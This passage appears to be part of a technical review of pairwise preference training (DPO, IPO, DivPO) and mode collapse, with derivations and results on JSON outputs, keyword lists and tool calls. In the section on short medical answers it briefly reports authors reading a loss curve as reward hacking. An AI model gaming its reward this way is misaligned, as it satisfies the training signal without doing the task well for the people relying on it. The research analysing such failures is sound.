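Rejection-sampling fine-tuning discards losing samples. Pairwise preference training pairs a losing sample with a winning one for the same prompt and trains on the difference between them. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced the best-known method of this kind, DPO, in *Direct Preference Optimization*. DPO has the same objective as RLHF, a high reward with a KL penalty. They credit the penalty with preserving diversity and preventing collapse onto single high-reward answers, but it does this in DPO only under certain conditions.

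### The loss, its gradient and its ideal solution

Let x be the prompt, y_w the preferred output and y_l the rejected one. π is the policy in training, and π_ref is the reference model, usually frozen. The margin Δ measures how far training has shifted the policy towards the preferred output, relative to the reference model:

Δ = log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x))

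The loss for one pair is

Loss = −log σ(β × Δ)

The function σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵘ) turns any number into a probability, and β sets how strongly training holds the policy to the reference model. Gradient descent moves the parameters in the direction

β × σ(−βΔ) × (∇ log π(y_w | x) − ∇ log π(y_l | x))

where ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the parameters. The term for y_w is the same one that ordinary fine-tuning on the winner would use. DPO subtracts the matching term for the loser and multiplies the result by a weight, σ(−βΔ), which starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the margin grows. Without this weight, Rafailov and colleagues found, the model can degenerate.

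The derivation assumes that a judge prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), which is the K-choice rule with two candidates. With unlimited pairs and a model that can represent any distribution, the loss is lowest at the policy that solves the KL-penalised objective described earlier:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. For the four bakery names, with rewards of 0.83, 0.81, 0.80 and 0.79 and β = 0.1, the ideal shares are 31%, 25%, 23% and 21%. One ideal round of best-of-4 would give The Corner Loaf 68%. Outputs with equal rewards keep the proportions they had in the reference model.

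### DPO and fine-tuning on one free slot

The format fixes much of a structured output. A free slot is a position where the format leaves the model a choice, such as the value of a JSON field. Suppose a prompt asks for a bakery logo, and the model returns {"shape": "round", "colour": "blue"} and {"shape": "round", "colour": "red"}. A judge prefers the blue one. The colour slot has four possible values, each a single token with a probability of 25%.

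The table compares a fine-tuning step of size 1 on the blue output with a DPO step large enough to give blue the same final probability. Each value's score can change independently of the others.

| Value | Before | After fine-tuning on blue | After DPO on blue over red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 25% | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| Red | 25% | 17.5% | 9.6% |
| Green | 25% | 17.5% | 21.4% |
| Grey | 25% | 17.5% | 21.4% |

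Fine-tuning on blue also lowers the score of every other value. Pairwise training subtracts the loser's gradient, which contains the same reductions, so they cancel. This leaves an increase in blue's score, an equal decrease in red's, and no change in green's or grey's. Green and grey lose some probability in this example only because the four probabilities must add up to 1. If blue had been less common than red, a small step would have raised the probabilities of green and grey.

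The DPO step leaves slightly less variety than fine-tuning, with an entropy of 1.79 bits compared with 1.83, because most of the probability that blue gains under DPO comes from one other value. DPO's advantage is that it takes less probability from values nobody compared, which may be good.

In pairwise preference training, the reference model also counteracts drift between equally good outputs over many steps. Suppose blue and red are equally good and each wins half of their comparisons. If the policy has drifted towards blue, steps where red wins carry more weight than steps where blue wins, so on average training brings the ratio of blue to red back to that of the reference model. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning has no such correction, so drift accumulates.

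The correction works only if equally good outputs are compared with each other. When the pairs come from a checker that marks outputs right or wrong, each pair has one correct output and one wrong one, so two correct outputs are never compared. If correct output A is more common than correct output B, A appears in more pairs and gets more updates that push its probability up. The feedback that Sinha and colleagues described for average reward can therefore occur in DPO too.

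### Shared prefixes and identical samples

Each logarithm in Δ is a sum over an output's tokens. The two outputs have the same tokens in the same contexts until the first token that differs, so the terms before that token cancel exactly. In the logo example, the terms for everything before the colour value cancel, including those for "round".

Fine-tuning on the blue output would also make "round" more likely and "square" less likely in the shape slot, although both samples were round and shape didn't affect the judge's choice. If an output has ten free slots, fine-tuning reinforces all ten choices, regardless of which ones made it win. DPO excludes only the choices that come before the first difference between the two samples.

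Two identical samples can't form a preference pair. If a developer draws two samples per prompt, the chance that they match is the collision probability, which rose from 25% to 73% in the earlier bakery example as one name's share grew to 85%. Drawing more samples delays the loss of signal. With one name at 85%, eight samples all match only about 27% of the time. Different samples also can't form a pair if they all pass the checker or all fail.

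DPO on fresh samples slows down as outputs converge because fewer prompts yield different responses to pair, whereas rejection-sampling fine-tuning keeps training on the repeated output. But a prompt without pairs provides no training signal to restore lost variety. DPO on a fixed dataset doesn't slow down this way, because the number of pairs stays the same however narrow the policy becomes.

In a real network, some of these statements stay exact and others do not:

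| Statement | With shared parameters |
|---|---|
| An identical prefix adds nothing to the gradient | Exact, but updates for later tokens can still change the prefix's probability |
| The weight σ(−βΔ) shrinks as the margin grows | Exact for the weight; the size of the whole step also depends on the two gradients |
| Identical samples give no gradient | Exact, but training on other prompts can still change this one |
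| Only the winner's and loser's scores move | Approximate, and sometimes badly wrong |

### Strict preferences and the growing margin

If a judge prefers one output with probability p, the average loss is lowest when βΔ = log(p / (1 − p)). With β = 0.1 and p = 50.5%, as for The Corner Loaf against The Golden Crust, the best ratio of their probabilities is 1.22 times the reference model's ratio. With p = 90%, it is 9¹⁰ times the reference model's ratio, or about 3.5 billion times. With p = 100%, the loss keeps falling however large Δ becomes.

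Automatic labels usually have p = 100%. A checker always ranks the right answer above the wrong one, and a fixed reward model always ranks the same two outputs the same way. If the reward model's scores decide the bakery comparison, The Corner Loaf always wins, and DPO becomes as insensitive to the size of the reward gap as best-of-n.

The shrinking weight does little to stop this at a low β. With β = 0.1, the weight has fallen only from 0.5 to 0.27 when Δ reaches 10, but the ratio of the two outputs' probabilities has changed by a factor of 22,000. In practice, the limited number of training steps does more to stop it.

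Identity Preference Optimisation (IPO) replaces the open-ended loss with one that has a target. *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Shi, Land and colleagues, 2024) gives the loss as (τΔ − ½)², which is lowest at Δ = 1/(2τ). With τ set to 0.1, the target is 5, so the ratio changes by a factor of about 148 even when one output always wins. That is still a large change, but going past the target raises the loss.

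### Collapse over repeated rounds

A developer can run DPO in rounds, each time sampling new pairs from the latest policy and using that policy as the new reference model. In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) prove that this process can collapse. They analyze one prompt with a finite list of responses and use two parameters, α and λ, each between 0 and 1. The new reference model is proportional to π_tᵅ × π_ref¹⁻ᵅ, where π_t is the current policy and π_ref is a fixed model, so when α = 1 the current policy becomes the reference model each round. A share λ of the samples comes from the current policy and the rest from a fixed distribution.

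The theorem requires a consistent ranking of the responses with no ties, and preferences that never weaken as the responses get further apart in that ranking. Every response must start with nonzero probability, and every round must minimize the DPO loss exactly. Under these conditions, if α = 1, the top response's probability approaches 1 and entropy approaches zero.

If α and λ are below 1, the fixed model keeps some influence, but the policy can still end up very concentrated. Provided that π_ref does not favour a worse response over a better one, the top response eventually has a probability of at least

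1 − 1 / (eᶜ − 1), with c = 2δ / (β × (1 − α))

This formula uses DPO's β, which is the inverse of Chen and colleagues' β. δ is the smallest gap in win rate between neighbours in the ranking, measured against opponents from the fixed sampling distribution, multiplied by 1 − λ. With δ = 0.05 and β = 0.1, the top response gets at least 84% when α is 0.5 and at least 99.995% when α is 0.9.

The mechanism is easiest to see when preferences follow the rule that DPO assumes. Chen and colleagues prove that the ideal solution then doesn't depend on which responses were sampled, so each round with a fully refreshed reference model multiplies every response's probability by exp(r/β), before rescaling. After t rounds,

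π_t(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(t × r(y) / β)

This is the K-choice result for many candidates, sped up by a factor of 1/β. At β = 0.1, the Corner Loaf would reach 99% after 24 rounds, whereas with a fixed reference model it would stay at 31% however many rounds the developer ran. For values of α in between, the policy settles at the same point as it would after a single round with a penalty of β × (1 − α).

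The no-ties condition excludes cases where several responses are equally good. If two responses tie for the top under DPO's assumed rule, exact rounds preserve the ratio of their probabilities. With finite samples, one response can gain a lead by chance. If the reference model is fully refreshed each round, that lead becomes part of the next round's reference, so drift would return.

Chen and colleagues tested this with simulations rather than by training language models. They used human ratings from HelpSteer, a public dataset, to build tables of preferences among four responses, then calculated how a policy would change under repeated IPO. In the 4,924 tables with a consistent ranking, average final entropy fell to nearly zero as α or the strength of the updates increased. In another 118 tables, preferences were circular, as in rock-paper-scissors, and the same increases made the probabilities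 oscillate more strongly. The simulations show that human ratings can produce the conditions for collapse. However, each comparison in the tables used a randomly chosen quality, such as correctness or verbosity, which is not how a person would compare two whole answers.

### When the preferred output becomes less likely

DPO rewards widening the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected outputs, and this gap can widen while both probabilities fall. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. If each output had its own independent score, a training step on a pair would always raise the preferred output's probability. That probability can therefore fall only if outputs share parameters or the same output is rejected in other pairs.

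Razin and colleagues reduced the problem to a very small case with one prompt, one preferred token and one rejected token. The prompt asked the model to agree or disagree with a statement. They fine-tuned three models on the preferred tokens and then ran DPO on a single prompt, repeating this with ten different prompts. The table gives the preferred token's average probability at the start and after its largest fall during training.

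| Model | Preferred over rejected | Before | After the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.69 more than after | 0.27 |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 | 0.39 |

When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer Yes to No, the probability of Yes started at 0.96. The probability lost by the preferred token sometimes went to harmless variants, such as "yes" in lower case. But when the preferred and rejected tokens were close in meaning, it often went to a token with the opposite meaning. For example, training OLMo-1B to prefer No to Never made Yes more likely.

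A DPO step can raise the score of a token that was neither preferred nor rejected, because of how the network computes scores. The network turns the text so far into a list of numbers, h, and scores each token by taking the inner product of h with that token's own vector. A DPO step moves h in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. Suppose the vectors had a single coordinate running from negative to affirmative, with Never at −2, No at −1 and Yes at +2. If No is preferred to Never, the difference is +1, so the step moves h in the affirmative direction. If h rises by 0.1, Never's score falls by 0.2, No's falls by 0.1 and Yes's rises by 0.2. The gap between No and Never grows as intended, but Yes gains most. Training also changes the tokens' own vectors, which can offset this effect or add to it.

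*3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar pattern in a small network with four prompts and ten possible responses. The preferred responses first gained probability, then lost it to two responses that never appeared in any pair. The paper attributes this to the preferred response's gradient fading as the rejected response's probability nears zero, while the rejected response's gradient grows without limit. That imbalance appears when the gradients are taken with respect to probabilities. With respect to log-probabilities, the two gradients are always equal in size and opposite in sign, and both fade, so the imbalance alone can't explain why the preferred response declines. The paper also says that the two responses fall together because they often share tokens and patterns, which fits better with the findings of Razin and colleagues.

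Likelihood displacement shows that DPO also affects outputs outside the preference pair. It is not necessarily mode collapse, because the probability that leaves the preferred output may spread over many others or gather on one.

### Pairs that differ in only a few tokens

Two JSON objects may differ in one value and then continue with identical tokens. Those later tokens do not cancel exactly, because they follow different contexts. If the network treated the two contexts as one, a DPO step would change the score of the next shared token in proportion to

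π(token after the rejected value) − π(token after the preferred value)

Suppose the model gives the right next token a probability of 99% after the preferred value and 90% after the rejected one. Subtracting the first from the second gives −0.09, so training lowers the score of a token that is correct in both outputs, whereas fine-tuning would have raised it. A long shared ending can contain many such tokens, and together these decreases may outweigh the gain at the value itself.

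Razin and colleagues prove more generally, for a simplified model, that the more similar the network's internal representations of the two outputs are, the more the preferred output's probability tends to fall. Their similarity score identified the pairs that caused most displacement in real datasets. In one experiment, preference training that was meant to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests instead cut its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs with the highest similarity scores prevented this and worked better than adding a fine-tuning term to the loss.

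Pal and colleagues designed DPO-Positive in 2024 for pairs like these. It adds a penalty when the preferred output becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. The penalty does not directly keep acceptable outputs outside the pair likely.

### Short medical answers

*Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal* (Tanna and Jindal, 2026) compared DPO with fine-tuning on short answers to medical exam questions. The models had to write out each answer, such as a drug name, instead of choosing a letter. For DPO, the correct answer was the preferred output and a randomly chosen wrong option was the rejected one. The table gives results on 500 test questions. Token F1 scores each answer from 0 to 1 by how many words it shares with the correct one.

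| Model | Exact match, fine-tuning | Exact match, DPO | Token F1, fine-tuning | Token F1, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 68.0% | 60.0% | 0.145 | 0.143 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.5% | 63.0% | 0.134 | 0.099 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 57.0% | 64.0% | 0.124 | 0.113 |

DPO trailed on two models. It led on Llama, the weakest model before training, but only on exact matches. Tanna and Jindal suggest that training with random wrong answers helps a model little if it is already accurate on the subject, and more if it is uncertain. Each DPO result comes from a single run, so the Llama result needs repeating before it can support that explanation.

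On Phi-3-mini and Qwen2.5-7B, the DPO loss dropped close to zero around step 400 and then rose to a plateau. Tanna and Jindal read this as reward hacking followed by mode collapse. The minimum loss of 0.066 with β = 0.1 suggests very large margins, with a Δ of about 27 if every pair has the same margin. One would expect margins this large when the same answer always wins. The lower accuracy is well documented, but the mode collapse is an inference, because neither the loss nor any other measurement in the experiment shows how varied the answers were.

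### Alternating the two losses on maths distractors

A distractor is a wrong option in a multiple-choice question, ideally one that a student would reach through a common error. For "Calculate 130% of 40", a student who adds the numbers gets 170. In *LOOKALIKE*, Parikh, Scarlatos and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to produce the distractor from the question and a description of the error. They used 1,434 questions with teachers' descriptions of the errors.

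Parikh and colleagues fine-tuned the model on human-written distractors and then had it generate more. They labeled a generated distractor as preferred if it exactly matched the human-written one and as rejected otherwise. With DPO alone, quality deteriorated after a few passes over the data, so they alternated DPO with fine-tuning, either from batch to batch or from one full pass to the next, and rebuilt the pairs after each pass. They compared this method with DPO-Positive and with a single loss that adds the DPO and fine-tuning losses.

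| Training | Distractors that exactly match |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 44.8% |
| DPO | 48.0% |
| DPO-Positive | 49.4% |
| DPO and fine-tuning losses added together | 49.6% |
| Alternating by batch | 50.8% |
| Alternating by full pass | 51.6% |

DPO helped here even without a second loss, unlike on two of the three medical models. One difference is that the rejected distractors were the model's own mistakes, which are probably more informative than random wrong options. But pairs made from the other human distractors for the same question did almost as well, reaching 47.7% with plain DPO and 51.4% with alternating by full pass. DPO-Positive added only 0.1 points with those pairs, compared with 1.4 with the model's own mistakes.

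Parikh and colleagues suggest that adding the losses makes their gradients conflict. The fine-tuning stages also return the model to human answers, unlike rejection-sampling fine-tuning on its own samples. The results measure accuracy on a task with one target per prompt, where concentration is desirable, so they can't show whether alternation preserves variety. On the reverse task, describing the error behind a distractor, the model sometimes copied a description from a similar training question, even with alternation.

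### What a hybrid loss adds

A hybrid loss combines DPO with the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the preferred output:

Loss = −log σ(β × Δ) − λ × log π(y_w | x)

Here λ sets the weight of the fine-tuning term, which counteracts likelihood displacement by continuing to raise the preferred output's probability after the DPO weight has shrunk. The term also restores the effects that DPO had cancelled. In the logo example, the scores of green and grey fall again, in proportion to λ and their probabilities, and "round" gains probability even though both samples contained it.

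Shi and colleagues found a related trade-off in models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Models that assigned a higher likelihood to preferred outputs recalled facts better, while those that assigned a slightly lower one tended to give more varied outputs and do better on new prompts. Maximizing the likelihood did not give the best performance. If variety matters, λ should therefore be no larger than needed to keep the likelihood of preferred outputs from falling.

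A fine-tuning term does not guarantee stable training either. In *One Byte, One Token*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) used a hybrid loss to stop a 27-billion-parameter model from repeating itself. It reduced repetition, but the model's score on 300 school mathematics problems fell from 97.7% to 80.7%. When they ran a round of rejection-sampling fine-tuning before the hybrid stage, the score was 92.7%. A later round nearly eliminated repetition, largely because the model had almost stopped writing out its reasoning. For logic problems, they had chosen the shortest correct answer as the preferred output, which systematically selected answers without reasoning. DPO trains on every systematic difference between preferred and rejected outputs, whether or not the developer meant to reward it.

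*Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024) adds a fine-tuning term to the DPO loss and trains over repeated rounds. In each round, the current model writes reasoning and answers for the training prompts, the answers are checked, and the next model trains on pairs of one correct and one incorrect output. This did better on reasoning tasks than either fine-tuning or standard DPO. Because the fine-tuning term applies only to outputs in a pair, a prompt whose samples are all correct contributes nothing to either part of the loss.

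## Why short, structured outputs collapse sooner

Many language-model outputs are only a few tokens long, such as search queries, category labels and tool calls (requests to other software). Others are longer but mostly fixed by a format, such as a JSON record with a few free slots. A model has to change far less to give the same query every time than to give the same essay, so a few rounds of training on selected samples could be enough to cause collapse. The arithmetic is simple, but few experiments test this directly.

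### The cost of settling on one output

When a model collapses onto one output, its KL divergence from the starting distribution is −log p, where p is that output's starting probability. In the five-output example, D started at 10%, so the divergence was 2.3 nats, which three ideal rounds of best-of-4 were enough to produce.

If a model's 300-token answers have an average entropy of 0.5 nats per token, a typical answer has a probability of about e⁻¹⁵⁰. Its log-probability must rise by about 150 nats before the policy produces it almost every time. One round of best-of-4 multiplies an output's probability by at most 4, which adds at most 1.39 nats, so this would take at least 109 rounds.

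The braces, quotation marks and key names in a 30-token JSON record are almost certain, so they barely lower the record's probability. Suppose the record has three free slots, each with four equally likely values. Each of the 64 possible records has a probability of 1/64. The top-ranked record's probability rises to 64% after three ideal rounds of best-of-4 and to 98% after four.

| Output | Cost of settling on it | Fewest ideal rounds of best-of-4 |
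|---|---|---|
| Any output that starts at 10% | 2.3 nats | 2 |
| Record with three free slots of 2 bits each | 4.2 nats | 3 |
| 300 tokens at 0.118 nats each | 35 nats | 26 |
| 300 tokens at 0.5 nats each | 150 nats | 109 |

Jin and colleagues measured an entropy of 0.118 nats per token after GRPO with one update per batch. The gap between short and long outputs is therefore smaller for a model that already has low entropy, but it remains large.

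These counts assume unlimited samples. If only one answer is kept, the model could memorise it perfectly in one round, but longer answers are harder to memorise. To give a 300-token answer a probability of 90%, the model must give each token an average probability of about 99.96%. For a record with three free slots, about 96.5% per slot is enough.

### Long answers can still narrow in content

A model can settle on one subject while its wording keeps varying, and this requires as little KL divergence from the original model as settling on one short output. Suppose 10% of a model's stories are about a lighthouse keeper and the reward model gives them all the same top score. Three ideal rounds of best-of-4 would raise their share to 99.9%, with a KL divergence of 2.3 nats from the original model. For 300-token stories, that averages less than 0.01 nats per token. The lighthouse stories could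 still differ from one another as much as they did before training.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports this kind of narrowing in two lineages of models trained with fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. The number of distinct word sequences stayed stable or rose, while the responses grew more alike in meaning. Diversity fell most on easier tasks with one dominant way of solving them. This fits the arithmetic, since a model needs to change little to settle on an approach it already uses often.

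Dang and colleagues describe their longer-trained Gemma model as putting most of its probability on a single line of reasoning for each problem, although their measures did not cover wording.

### What an average over tokens misses

Training logs often report entropy as an average over tokens. The 30-token record has three free slots of 2 bits each and 27 tokens with almost no entropy, so its average is only 0.2 bits before any collapse. If one slot collapses completely, the average falls by 0.07 bits. A small change in formatting can hide a drop of that size.

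The table shows the record before training and after three possible changes. "Lowest field" is the entropy of the least varied field, measured across many records.

| Policy | Average per token | Lowest field | Whole record | Chance that two records match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.20 bits | 2 bits | 6 bits | 1.6% |
| One field always has the same value | 0.13 bits | 0 bits | 4 bits | 6.3% |
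| The first field determines the other two | 0.07 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits | 25% |
| One field always has the same value, and the keys come in random order | 0.22 bits | 0 bits | 6.6 bits | 1.0% |

Random key order raises both the average and the entropy of the whole record, even though one field has collapsed. Three keys have six possible orders, which adds 2.6 bits of entropy unrelated to content. Sorting the keys before comparing records removes this effect. When one field determines the others, each field looks as varied as before, and only the whole-record measures show the loss. A developer therefore needs both per-field and whole-record measures.

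One can estimate the entropy of the whole record by adding up the negative log-probabilities of its sampled tokens and averaging the totals over many records, without dividing by length. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) compares four entropy measures and concludes that only this joint entropy captures the uncertainty over complete texts. One of its test cases is a generator that always emits the same sequence of many different tokens, which has zero joint entropy despite the variety within each output.

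For a single field, the simplest measure is the collision probability, estimated as the share of sampled pairs with the same value. Entropy calculated from counts is less reliable in small samples. With 16 samples it can't exceed 4 bits, even if the policy chooses evenly among hundreds of values.

The same approach works for longer texts once someone defines the fields. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026), a language model labels each story with its main character's name, location, genre and five other attributes. The paper calculates the entropy of the labels in each category and averages the results. Reporting the eight entropies separately would be safer, because an average can hide the collapse of one category. For mathematics, *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* counts the different final answers among k samples, which in effect treats the answer as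 a short field at the end of a long text.

*Evaluation Blindness* cites Pandey's study of AI agents as an example of a collapse that accuracy did not reveal. Over five evaluation periods, output diversity fell by a factor of 6.5 while accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88.

### Imaginary people in JSON

In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran one of the few training experiments on short structured outputs. They used a single prompt to have Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generate a random person as a JSON object with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. The reward was 1 for a valid object with all three attributes and nothing else, and 0 otherwise, so all valid people received the same reward.

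The untrained model's most common choice of name was Astrid, which it gave more than 10% of the time. Raising the temperature did not solve the problem, because quality dropped sharply.

Supervised fine-tuning trained the model on its own valid outputs, which is threshold selection. DPO used valid outputs as preferred and invalid ones as rejected. Each method had an offline version, which drew samples before training, and an online version, which drew new ones at every training step.

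Lanchantin and colleagues then drew 10,000 outputs from each model at temperature 1. The table gives the number of distinct values divided by the number of valid outputs. DivPO is their method.

| Model or training | Valid JSON | First names | Cities | Occupations | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, untrained | 45.51% | 30.45% | 13.82% | 27.93% | 24.07% |
| GPT-4o | 100.00% | 2.55% | 0.74% | 0.38% | 1.22% |
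| Fine-tuning, offline | 99.58% | 22.18% | 9.14% | 20.98% | 17.43% |
| Fine-tuning, online | 99.54% | 24.92% | 6.92% | 19.46% | 17.10% |
| DPO, offline | 99.25% | 22.95% | 10.44% | 27.92% | 20.44% |
| DPO, online | 99.99% | 11.61% | 3.19% | 10.82% | 8.54% |
| DivPO by word frequency, offline | 98.73% | 49.68% | 27.87% | 57.47% | 45.01% |
| DivPO by word frequency, online | 99.80% | 52.04% | 45.35% | 65.03% | 54.14% |
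| DivPO by probability, offline | 97.32% | 48.89% | 29.86% | 58.44% | 45.73% |
| DivPO by probability, online | 98.26% | 53.85% | 29.21% | 55.77% | 46.28% |

The comparison with the untrained model is unreliable because fewer than half of that model's outputs were valid. New values become rarer as a sample grows, so the ratio tends to fall when a model produces more valid outputs, even if its choices are just as varied.

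Converted to counts, the percentages are about 1,390 different names in 4,551 valid outputs for the untrained model and about 2,210 in 9,958 for the offline fine-tuned model. A random 4,551 of the fine-tuned model's outputs would contain, on average, somewhere between 1,010 and 2,210 different names. The untrained model's count falls within that range, so these figures don't show whether fine-tuning made the names less varied.

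The model trained with online DPO clearly lost variety. It produced about 1,160 different names, 320 cities and 1,080 occupations, fewer than the untrained model in every category, even though it had more than twice as many valid outputs. GPT-4o was even less varied, with 255 names, 74 cities and 38 occupations in 10,000 outputs, although OpenAI has not made public how it trained the model.

The trained models can be compared with one another because nearly all their outputs were valid. Online fine-tuning gave fewer cities and occupations than offline fine-tuning but more names, and the averages were almost equal. Repeated sampling from the latest policy therefore did not cause a clear collapse here, which agrees with the theory of threshold selection.

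Online DPO had less than half the variety of offline DPO. Longer training may explain part of the difference, since the online model came from step 400 and the offline one from step 50. The choice of pairs probably also contributed, because no pair contained two valid people, so a common person could appear as the preferred output more often than a rare one. Prefix cancellation could not protect the slots when an invalid output differed from a valid one at the first token, for example because it began with a sentence of ordinary text.

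### How Diverse Preference Optimization chooses its pairs

Diverse Preference Optimization, or DivPO, keeps the DPO loss and changes which outputs form a pair. For each prompt, it works as follows:

1. Sample a pool of outputs and score each with the reward.
2. Put outputs whose reward is close to the highest in one set, and outputs whose reward is close to the lowest in another. A setting ρ defines "close" as a percentage of the range between the lowest and highest rewards.
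3. Take the rarest output in the high-reward set as the preferred one, and the most common output in the low-reward set as the rejected one.

"Rare" can mean that the policy gives the output a low probability, that its words are uncommon in the pool, or that a language-model judge rates it the most unusual.

In this task, every valid output has the same reward, so both sets contain all the valid outputs. DivPO then prefers a rare person to a common one. If a tenth of the people in the pool are named Astrid and only one is named Ngozi, training on a pair of them can raise Ngozi's probability and lower Astrid's. The frequency version picks one of the three attributes at random for each comparison. Lanchantin and colleagues also included ordinary pairs of a valid and an invalid output to keep the format correct.

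The online frequency version averaged 54.14%, compared with 8.54% for online DPO. The paper's headline figure of 45.6% is the difference in percentage points. The online version recalculates which values are common as the policy changes, so a name that becomes too popular can turn into a rejected example. This may be why it did better than the offline version, particularly on cities.

Quality hardly changed according to the reward model ArmoRM, which gave every model in the table an average score between 0.134 and 0.142. But a count of 4,500 distinct cities doesn't show that all of them exist.

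### One round of best-of-100

A second task in the same paper is closer to RAFT's training method. Lanchantin and colleagues prompted Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for five words that could appear in a story with a given title, and generated 100 lists for each of 5,000 titles. For fine-tuning, they used only the list that ArmoRM scored highest for each title. For DPO, they paired it with the lowest-scoring list. They then sampled 16 lists for each of 1,000 other titles, so each title could have at most 80 distinct words.

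| Training | Distinct words in 16 lists | Average reward | Win rate against the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8 | 0.118 | – |
| Fine-tuning on the best of 100 | 22.8 | 0.175 | 82.9% |
| DPO, best against worst | 31.1 | 0.176 | 83.5% |
| DivPO by probability, ρ = 10% | 34.3 | 0.172 | 84.1% |
| DivPO by probability, ρ = 30% | 54.3 | 0.165 | 67.7% |
| DivPO by probability, ρ = 50% | 72.1 | 0.145 | 39.7% |

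A single round of selection more than halved the number of distinct words. The test titles were not in the training set, so the model had learned to write narrower lists in general rather than memorising the winning ones. Fine-tuning lost more variety than DPO at nearly the same reward, the opposite of the online result for imaginary people. The two tasks differ in both their prompts and their sample selection, so neither method is always safer.

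For the title "The Eyes of the World", "witness" appeared 11 times in the DPO model's 16 lists and "global" 10 times. The DivPO model's most common word, "omniscient", appeared five times. The two sets of lists had the same average reward.

The same paper shows how a longer text can hide narrowing. The untrained Llama model turned each list into a one-paragraph story. Stories based on the fine-tuned model's lists contained 704 distinct words per title, compared with 766 for the untrained model's lists. The loss was 52% in the keywords but only 8% in the stories, because most of the words in a story do not come from the list.

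### Asking for JSON changes the starting point

How quickly a policy collapses also depends on how varied its outputs are when training begins, and the requested format can affect that variety. In *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, Tapan Parikh (2026) gave 44 models 31 short prompts, such as "Name a tree", that each had many acceptable answers. Every model answered each prompt four times in plain text and four times in JSON, at a requested temperature of 1.

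The most common answer to "Pick a word" was "serendipity". Its share of all the models' answers rose from 41% in plain text to 64% in JSON, and the number of different answers fell from 52 to 36. The most common answer was the same in both formats in 28 of the 31 categories.

These shares pool the answers of all 44 models, so they mainly show that different models' answers became more alike. Variety within each model changed much less on average, with the ratio of distinct answers to samples falling from 0.42 to 0.39. Some models still narrowed considerably, such as DeepSeek-V3.2, which fell from 0.56 to 0.42.

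Format can also change which answer a model favours. Claude Fable 5 never chose cerulean as a colour in plain text but chose it every time in JSON. A developer who measures variety in chat may therefore learn little about the same model's answers in a JSON field.

The effect was similar for XML but not significant for YAML or CSV over the full set of prompts. Answers in square brackets became slightly more varied. Parikh suspects that training models to use tools, which often involves JSON, is a large part of the cause, but prompting finished models can't settle this. The experiment involved no training, so its results describe the distribution from which training would start and don't show how training would change it.

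One model in the study, Granite, produced correctly formatted CSV only about 1% of the time, and its malformed replies made it look 1.49 bits more distinctive than in plain text. Parikh therefore compared only models that followed each format at least 90% of the time.

Chat templates also seem to make outputs less varied. A template surrounds an instruction with markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) compared full templates with bare instructions on nine tasks and five models. The bare instruction gave more varied outputs in 41 of the 45 comparisons. On one story-completion task, the average distance in meaning between Llama-3-8B-Instruct's responses was 0.19 with the full template and 0.38 with the bare instruction.

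In a separate test with 128 instructions, the template lowered entropy during the first 50 tokens. A query or label is much shorter than that, so this reduction could affect the entire output. But Yun and colleagues tested stories, explanations and recommendations, not queries or labels.

Some of the extra variety may have come from worse answers. When a reward model selected the best of up to 32 responses, the selected responses were better with the template than with the bare instruction. But a small Llama model that Yun and colleagues trained and prompted without a template did better still, and its outputs were more varied on eight of the nine tasks. Good answers did not require the template's narrower distribution, at least in that experiment.

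### Evidence from queries, moves and tool calls

A direct test would run rejection-sampling fine-tuning for several rounds on queries, labels, tool calls or short descriptions, and measure the variety of each field after every round. There seems to be no published experiment of this kind. The keyword task covers only one round, and the results for imaginary people cover variety only at the end of training.

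*Don't lie to your friends* (Eisenstein, Aghajani and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest multi-round experiment with tool calls, which used ReST to teach a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model when to search. In the paper's method, collaborative self-play, one copy of the model passes a factual question to two others, one that can search Wikipedia and one that can search medical abstracts. Each of these two can search, answer directly or give a guess marked as uncertain. The reward is a score for how well the final answer matches the correct one, minus a small penalty for each search.

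The model attempts each question 32 times. Eisenstein and colleagues group these attempts by their sequence of actions, such as asking, searching and answering, and find the sequence with the highest average reward. If that average exceeds 0.1, they train the model on the steps of the best attempt with that sequence. Averaging makes it less likely that one lucky guess decides which actions the model learns. They keep only one attempt per question, so the number of kept samples, m, is 1.

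Before training, the model searched for almost every question. After three rounds, it searched for between 10% and 48% of them, depending on the search tool and the dataset, so a distribution over a few short actions can change a lot in three rounds. But the penalty was meant to reduce searching, and the model also became better at judging when a search would help.

Eisenstein and colleagues do not report mode collapse and did not measure diversity. The search rate can't substitute for a diversity measure, because a rate of 48% could mean that the model searches about half the time on every question, or that it always searches for some questions and never for others. Searching less did lower the model's score on EntityQuestions, a dataset outside the training set. With Wikipedia search, the model scored 0.434, down from 0.521 before training, when it searched nearly every time.

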